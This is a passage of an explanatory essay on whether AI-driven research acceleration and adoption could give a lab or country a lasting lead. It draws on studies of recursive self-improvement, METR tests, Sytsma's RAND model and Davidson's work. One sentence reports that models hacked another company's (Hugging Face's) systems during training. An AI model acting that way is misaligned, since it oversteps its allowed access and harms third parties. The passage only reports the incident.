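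METR also tested AI agents on a research problem. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each further 1% gain in speed. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and started them from a highly optimised version from March 2026, but they made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but a laboratory at the frontier is often in the same position.

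None of this shows that AI progress as a whole has become much faster. Epoch AI's growth rate for the frontier is an average since September 2024, and Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research until early 2026, so the average would hardly reflect that change. Models released in 2026 also came partly from earlier research.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Each generation of AI may speed up research on the next, but each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Economists describe the contest between these effects with a model of innovation from the 1990s:

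growth rate of efficiency = (research effort)^λ ÷ (efficiency already reached)^β

Efficiency here means how little computing power an algorithm needs to reach a given result. The exponent λ measures how much adding research effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. In the simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so doubling efficiency lets the laboratory run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

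Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, used past data to estimate how much research effort improves AI software. They conclude that once AI can do all the research, the feedback from better AI doing better research could overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements, even without more chips. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, add a limit on how efficient software can become. This limit matters for a lead because a laboratory that reaches it can make no further efficiency gains while its rival catches up.

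In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether the feedback is already strong enough while people still do part of the research. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set λ ÷ β at 1. That is exactly the borderline in the simplest case, so a small error in either estimate would reverse the answer to Eth and Davidson's question.

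On their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable benefit. If AI has since made them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, their productivity has grown by about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and the gain of 1.4 to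 2 times reported in METR's survey would imply only 2 to 4% per point.

They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger. OpenAI, for instance, reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the researchers work at METR, which describes the calculation as "very loose" in a note on the study (METR, 2026) and says that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. I treat the 9% as reasonable evidence about 2025 and early 2026 but weak evidence about 2027.

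A short lead could also stretch without self-sustaining feedback. In the four-month example, the leader's research speeds up tenfold only once, and the gap still reaches 40 months. In its outside review, METR makes a related criticism, that Anthropic's risk report overlooks the possibility of a large acceleration before AI does all the research.

AI may instead produce a short spurt of progress. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI helps most where a computer can quickly check whether a change worked.

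*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds the delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results from it. If the leader is four months ahead and needs three months to train a better model, test it and give it to its researchers, it can complete only one round of improvement before the rival starts its own. If it needs two weeks, it can complete eight.

### Chips, secrets and money

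AI researchers need chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. A laboratory with ten times as many ideas and the same number of chips would have to leave most of the ideas untested. Some algorithmic improvements also work only in very large models, so they might be of little use until the laboratory had more computing power for training.

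Eth and Davidson think there are ways around both this bottleneck and the months it takes to train a model from scratch, since more efficient algorithms have in the past reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. They may well be right about small experiments, but such efficiency gains help less if researchers can learn what they need only from the largest ones.

A shortage of chips would slow the leader down, but it could also make its lead last longer. If research depends mainly on good ideas, a rival with equally good AI moves just as fast. If it depends mainly on chips, a rival with half as many chips as the leader is slower at every level of capability, so it falls further behind in time. American export controls, which Narayanan and Kapoor think set China back only a few months, could then set it back further.

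Theft shortens a lead. An AI model is a file, and a rival that stole a one-month-old copy would be one month behind instead of four, if it had enough chips to run the model. In 2019 Kokotajlo thought a leading laboratory could keep most of its secrets for years. He later said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that it was "quite plausible" that China could steal an American company's best model.

Imitators can also learn a lot without stealing. They can read published research, hire people who have left the leading laboratory, and study the answers its public models give. A laboratory that hid everything would cut off these sources, but it would also lose the customers who help pay for its chips, which cost billions of dollars. If AI were making the rest of the economy grow quickly, competitors that sold their models could soon afford more computing power than a secretive laboratory funded only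 by investors. A government could keep a secret project going much longer, because it can tax the companies that sell their models.

Kokotajlo considered whether the other laboratories could form a coalition and share their discoveries with everyone except the leader. He thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people who talk face to face. If chips matter more than talent, as the spending on experiments suggests, a coalition would be easier to organise, since governments can pool money and computing power by agreement.

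The leader may also have to pause for its own safety. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after its models hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In the four-month example, the leader would lose 20 of its 40 months of progress if it paused for two months after both sides had sped up.

### From better AI to force or output

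Even a leader that kept all 40 months would have better AI but the same factories and armed forces as before. In Kokotajlo's comparison, Germany in 1939 already had tanks, aircraft and millions of trained soldiers.

The leader's AI might also have improved mainly at skills that add little to its economic or military power. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the narrow ones at first, because computers can check results in programming and mathematics quickly and cheaply. A laboratory might then make 40 months of progress in four months at writing efficient code, but much less at planning a military campaign or running a factory. But they also warn that small differences in skill between companies or countries could lead to large differences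 in power, and that an advanced narrow system might discover methods that work more broadly.

If the new abilities are broad, the time needed to use them becomes the main limit. Suppose the leader's AI designs a better missile defence that takes six years to build. Four months later, the rival has equally good AI and starts building the same system. Unless the leader builds faster, its defence will be working only four months before the rival's, however far ahead its laboratory was when the design was new. The leader's next designs would be better still, but to benefit from them it would have to replace its equipment every few months. Armies in Ukraine have managed this with small drones, but no country has done it with submarines or missile defences.

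## How slow adoption could still build a lasting advantage

The missile-defence example assumed that both countries needed six years to build the system. If the rival needed ten, it would finish more than four years after the leader. The lag argument's fourth premise, that leads in invention last only months, doesn't rule this out, because a country can lose its lead in AI models and stay ahead in using them. American factories kept their lead in using electricity for years.

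### What competitors can't buy

The intangible capital that makes a technology slow to pay off can also make its benefits hard to copy. Once a dental practice has adapted to a new computer, a competitor can buy the same machine in an afternoon, but not the receptionist's sense of which patients to remind by phone. Much of this knowledge is tacit and specific to one practice's staff and patients, so a competitor that hired the receptionist would still have to work out its own version.

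In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen look for such an advantage in the computer age. American output per hour grew 1.3% a year in 1980–95 and 2.2% a year in 1995–2006, while growth in Europe fell from 2.3% to 1.4%. European companies could buy the same computers at about the same prices, and productivity growth at European makers of computers and chips sped up much as it did at American ones. Europe fell behind mainly in industries that use computers heavily, such as retail and wholesale trade.

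The United States may simply be a better place to use computers, with a larger market, lighter regulation and more graduates. To test this, the researchers looked at American-owned businesses in Britain, which work under British conditions. Their data covered more than 11,000 shops, offices and factories between 1995 and 2003. In industries that use computers heavily, they estimate that doubling a site's computer capital was associated with 4.9% higher productivity if the owner was an American multinational, compared with 1.2% if the owner was British or another foreign multinational.

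Bloom and colleagues also studied sites that changed hands, to check whether American companies had simply bought the British businesses that already used computers best. The sites that American companies bought had gained about as much from their computers as other sites before the takeover, and gained more afterwards. Takeovers by other multinationals had no such effect.

Data on firms in seven European countries suggest that American firms owed most of their advantage with computers to how they managed people. They promoted and rewarded good workers more aggressively and removed poor ones faster. The researchers give the example of American banks in the 1980s, which had to redesign almost everyone's job because cash machines did much of the tellers' work and personal computers let staff sell mortgages and insurance on the bank floor.

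European managers could have adopted the same practices, but existing firms seldom change how they manage people. When a government deregulates an industry or opens it to imports, much of the productivity gain comes from better firms growing and worse ones closing. This shift takes longer where competition is weak. World Management Survey's *Original Papers* summarises research that found a long tail of extremely badly managed firms, particularly in industries with little competition and in family firms that pass control to the eldest son.

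The resulting advantage lasted, but it was small. The researchers estimate that better use of computers added about 0.4 percentage points a year to American productivity growth relative to Europe's between 1995 and 2004, roughly half of the difference. Over nine years that comes to less than 4%. The takeovers also show that an owner can move these practices to another country within a few years. Strategic rivals are less likely than allies to let each other's companies buy their shops and factories, so an American advantage over China might last longer than one over Britain.

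### Advantages of coming second

Followers also have advantages. They can copy a finished design, skip the experiments that failed and build new factories without first writing off old ones. Japanese weavers went straight from hand looms to electrically powered looms, and Germany had fewer old battleships than Britain to replace after 1906.

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) gives more recent examples. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the 20th century by adopting existing technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving American companies' training techniques. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons before answering, included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used for each answer. Davidson thinks this announcement alone made similar systems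 much easier to build.

Suppose two countries are reorganising their firms around AI, and a quarter of the leader's effort goes into changes that fail. The rival starts four months later, sees what failed and skips it. It therefore does in three months what takes the leader four, and catches up 16 months after the leader began. After that it has nobody to copy and must make its own mistakes. Copying can therefore erase a lead, but it can't by itself put the follower in front. Having fewer old factories could put it in front, because the leader's firms may go on using theirs for decades.

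How long a lead lasts depends largely on what the follower has to copy. A follower in another country can copy a training technique as soon as someone publishes it, but may need years to learn how to run a warehouse with AI. Failed attempts are also harder to see from outside, because companies rarely advertise them.

### When learning from use outruns imitation

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, builds a mathematical model in which a leader gains from experience while a follower tries to catch up by imitation. The model tracks how far ahead the leader is in technology (how good its AI is), deployment (how much of the economy's work AI does) and hardware (chips, data centres and electricity). Each gap is a difference in natural logarithms, so a gap of 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much.

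Once the initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, two equations decide whether the lead grows:

yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

If λx and λz are negative, each gap would close if the other did not exist. When λx is −0.14, for example, imitation would halve the technology gap in about five years. The other two terms, β and ρ, counteract this. β measures how much wide use improves a country's AI, since use produces data and reveals faults. ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use.

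A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ ÷ |λz|, the size at which imitation removes as much as better technology adds. In the same way, a deployment gap of 1 can sustain a technology gap of β ÷ |λx|. If the product of these two numbers is greater than 1, each gap supports a larger one in the other, and both keep growing. With both λs negative, this happens when:

βρ > λxλz

The table applies the condition to two of Sytsma's illustrative cases. The income figures come from a simplified calculation that assumes the leader starts about 5% ahead in both technology and deployment, hardware never runs short, and investment adjusts immediately.

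| | "Scaling wall" | "Development flywheel" |
|---|---|---|
| λx and λz | −0.25 each | −0.2 each |
| β | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| ρ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| βρ | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| λxλz | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| Leader's income ÷ follower's, at the start | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| After 1 year | 1.09 | 1.22 |
| After 3 years | 1.06 | 2.3 |
| After 5 years | 1.04 | 27 |

In the flywheel case the leader pulls away even though imitation is fairly quick and AI does not improve itself. The figure of 27 is not a forecast, because the rates can't stay constant across such large gaps. After ten years the same calculation gives a ratio 48 digits long. Sytsma notes that if imitation became stronger as the gap widened, a runaway lead could settle at a very large but finite size.

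In practice the leader would soon run short of hardware, and could then expand its use of AI only as fast as it added chips and data centres, but its higher income would help pay for them. With Sytsma's other values for the flywheel case, the gaps still widen when hardware is short, but they take about four and a half years to double instead of one. He describes scarce hardware as a possible "moat" for the leader, because the follower has less income to spend on it.

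### Slow investment delays the lead

Sytsma also compares economies where ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, adjusts quickly with those where it adjusts slowly. Suppose the leader's technology and deployment would eventually give it twice the follower's income. If capital adjusts slowly, the leader is about 62% richer at first and approaches twice the follower's income as it invests. If capital wears out at 10% a year, the leader takes about ten years to cover half of the remaining distance.

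But ordinary capital does not appear in the equations for technology and deployment, so the gaps in both keep growing however slowly the leader adds capital. When hardware is plentiful, slow capital adjustment delays a runaway lead but does not prevent it.

The lag argument depends more on firms that are slow to reorganise than on a shortage of buildings and machines. Slow reorganisation would reduce ρ, because better AI would take longer to spread. In the flywheel case, if nothing else changed, ρ would have to fall from 0.9 to below 0.045 before the gaps began to close. But the follower's firms have to reorganise too, and if they are slow, λz moves closer to zero. If ρ and λz shrink in the same proportion, so do both sides of the inequality, and the lead still grows, but more slowly.

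A long delay does not by itself show that a lead will fade. It favours the follower if the leader's firms adapt slowly and the follower can copy their results quickly, but it favours the leader if each country has to learn the same lessons by itself.

### 4,000 simulated contests

Nobody knows these rates for advanced AI, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each run began with a head start, a period in which the leader gained in technology, deployment and hardware for reasons outside the model. This differs from a lead in calendar time. At the average rate in the simulations, a three-month head start put the leader about 13% ahead in each area, and a 24-month head start made it 2.7 times as strong in each. The table shows the results after 20 simulated years.

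| Head start | Capital adjustment | Gap closes | Gap widens, but less than hundredfold | Hundredfold income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common but did not change how often the gap closed, because in the equations whether the gap grows or closes depends on the four rates, not on the size of the initial lead. If the model is right, whether a country learns from use faster than others can copy it matters more than whether it starts three months or two years ahead.

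Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% included self-improving AI. These runs took about ten years on average to reach it. The 82 runs that did so without self-improving AI took longer, with a median of about 14.5 years according to Sytsma's shorter essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*. In 80 of the 82, the leader reinvested its higher income in scarce hardware. Only two relied on the flywheel alone, because a leader that deploys AI that quickly usually runs short of hardware.

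These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. Any value above zero means that a technology gap widens by itself, which is how the model represents self-improving AI. About five-eighths of the runs therefore assumed self-improvement from the start, and within his ranges every such run diverges. Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, found that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

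The upper limit of 0.50 is based on Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much AI could speed up software research. Sytsma calculated it by assuming that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after rivals imitate the leader. The quarter is only an assumption, and a smaller fraction would have given a lower limit and fewer runaway leads.

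About 1,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a negative λx. Of those, more than half converged, only about one in eighteen reached a hundredfold gap within 20 years, and the rest diverged more slowly. This result is more relevant for anyone who expects AI to resemble earlier technologies. It suggests that a lead can last without self-improvement but rarely becomes overwhelming.

Even these runs may favour the leader too much. Sytsma drew β and ρ uniformly from between 0 and 1 because there was no evidence to narrow the range. With both at their average of 0.5, βρ is 0.25. When λx and λz are both negative, the largest value of λxλz in his ranges is 0.108. The average draw therefore produces a growing lead when hardware is plentiful, even against the fastest imitators.

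The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so an extra AI worker adds as much to the labour supply whether a country already has a billion of them or none. Demirer and colleagues found evidence against this assumption in software, where code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. When an appendix to Sytsma's report relaxes the assumption, a decisive economic advantage remains possible. But as long as people still do much of the work, each addition of AI raises output by less, which weakens the feedback.

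Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. In one set of simulated policies, the follower restricted the leader's chips and ability to expand, which slowed the leader's research and deployment. At their strongest, these policies prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI but in only 12% of the cases with it. Weaker action taken earlier generally worked better than stronger action taken later. A government that waited because adoption was slow could therefore miss the period when it had the most influence.

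### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson considers a more extreme outcome, in which one country comes to produce almost all of the world's output. Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, so two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. If AI and robots could do all kinds of work, a country could spend its output on more of them and so produce still more. Davidson argues that growth would then keep speeding up, though he notes that most economists do not expect a significant acceleration. He illustrates it with this equation:

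output after t years = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, and k sets the pace of growth. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and another with 1, and k is 0.02. At first they grow by 4% and 2% a year. The larger economy is 2.7 times the size of the smaller after 10 years, 6 times after 20 and 26 times after 24.

Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries together could outgrow it. A country or bloc would have to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks an AI lead could raise the United States' share above that level. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a comparable gain would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more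 than half.

But no country makes everything it needs, so a sudden end to trade would hurt every country. Davidson imagines output falling to a third of its earlier level everywhere. A leader with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half afterwards, and it could reduce the damage by cutting trade gradually.

Davidson finds it much harder to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and manual workers are. An American system might teach German workers to build robots in a German factory, and the robots would then be in Germany. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It would have to block many sales that would enrich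 its own companies. He thinks this would most likely happen through a coalition that extends today's controls on AI chips.

A LessWrong commenter replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects secrets to become easier to keep, because once AI systems do all the research, no human researcher will know enough to leak anything, and foreign governments won't be able to place a human spy among the researchers. The commenter thinks even a small country could then outgrow the others with a head start of "Years definitely, months maybe", unless they attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Such secrecy could protect the research but not the products, since foreign engineers could still take apart any robot they bought.

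A lead of months would also give the United States very little time to triple its output, which it would need to do to match the rest of the world combined. Davidson estimates that soon after AGI, the stock of machines and other physical capital might double in about a year. If the whole American economy grew at that pace for seven months, the average gap between American and Chinese models, it would be about 1.5 times as large and produce a third of world output. The United States would need either much faster growth or a way to slow its rivals after they had equally good AI.

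Davidson describes one way to make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took control of most of the rest while it was ahead might keep its advantage after others had caught up technologically. Other countries would have to let this happen, and those with nuclear weapons might not.

### American and Chinese strengths

If the lasting advantage comes from using AI, the country with the best models may not gain it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* suggests that China could gain it without leading in models, because China has shown that it can deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale. Narayanan and Kapoor see China's position differently. They consider it weaker in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training than in models.

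These judgements concern different parts of the problem, and both could be right. A country can add hardware by building power stations and data centres quickly. In 2024 China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and its factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Digitised records and trained staff determine how readily firms can use better AI when it arrives. This readiness corresponds to ρ in Sytsma's model. A country could have plenty of hardware but leave much of it idle because its firms were not ready to use it.

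China's hardware is also uneven, with abundant electricity but limited access to the best chips. Sytsma treats hardware as a single quantity, although he accepts that a chip shortage might limit the training of large models while an energy shortage limited their use. Export controls could therefore hold back training in China while an electricity shortage held back use in the United States.

American companies may have an advantage in learning from how people use their models. A company that runs its model on its own computers can often see where the model fails its customers. The best Chinese models are open-weight, which helps them spread but means their developers miss much of what users do with them. Some users publish improvements, which makes up for some of this, but American companies can see those too.

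The earlier American success with computers is weaker evidence about AI. Bloom and colleagues compared American companies with European ones, and Chinese companies may reorganise faster than European companies did. The management practices that helped with computers concerned hiring, rewarding and dismissing people, so they may matter less if AI takes over much of the work. Neither country seems to have much extra income from AI to reinvest yet, because AI's effect on national productivity still looks small even in the United States.
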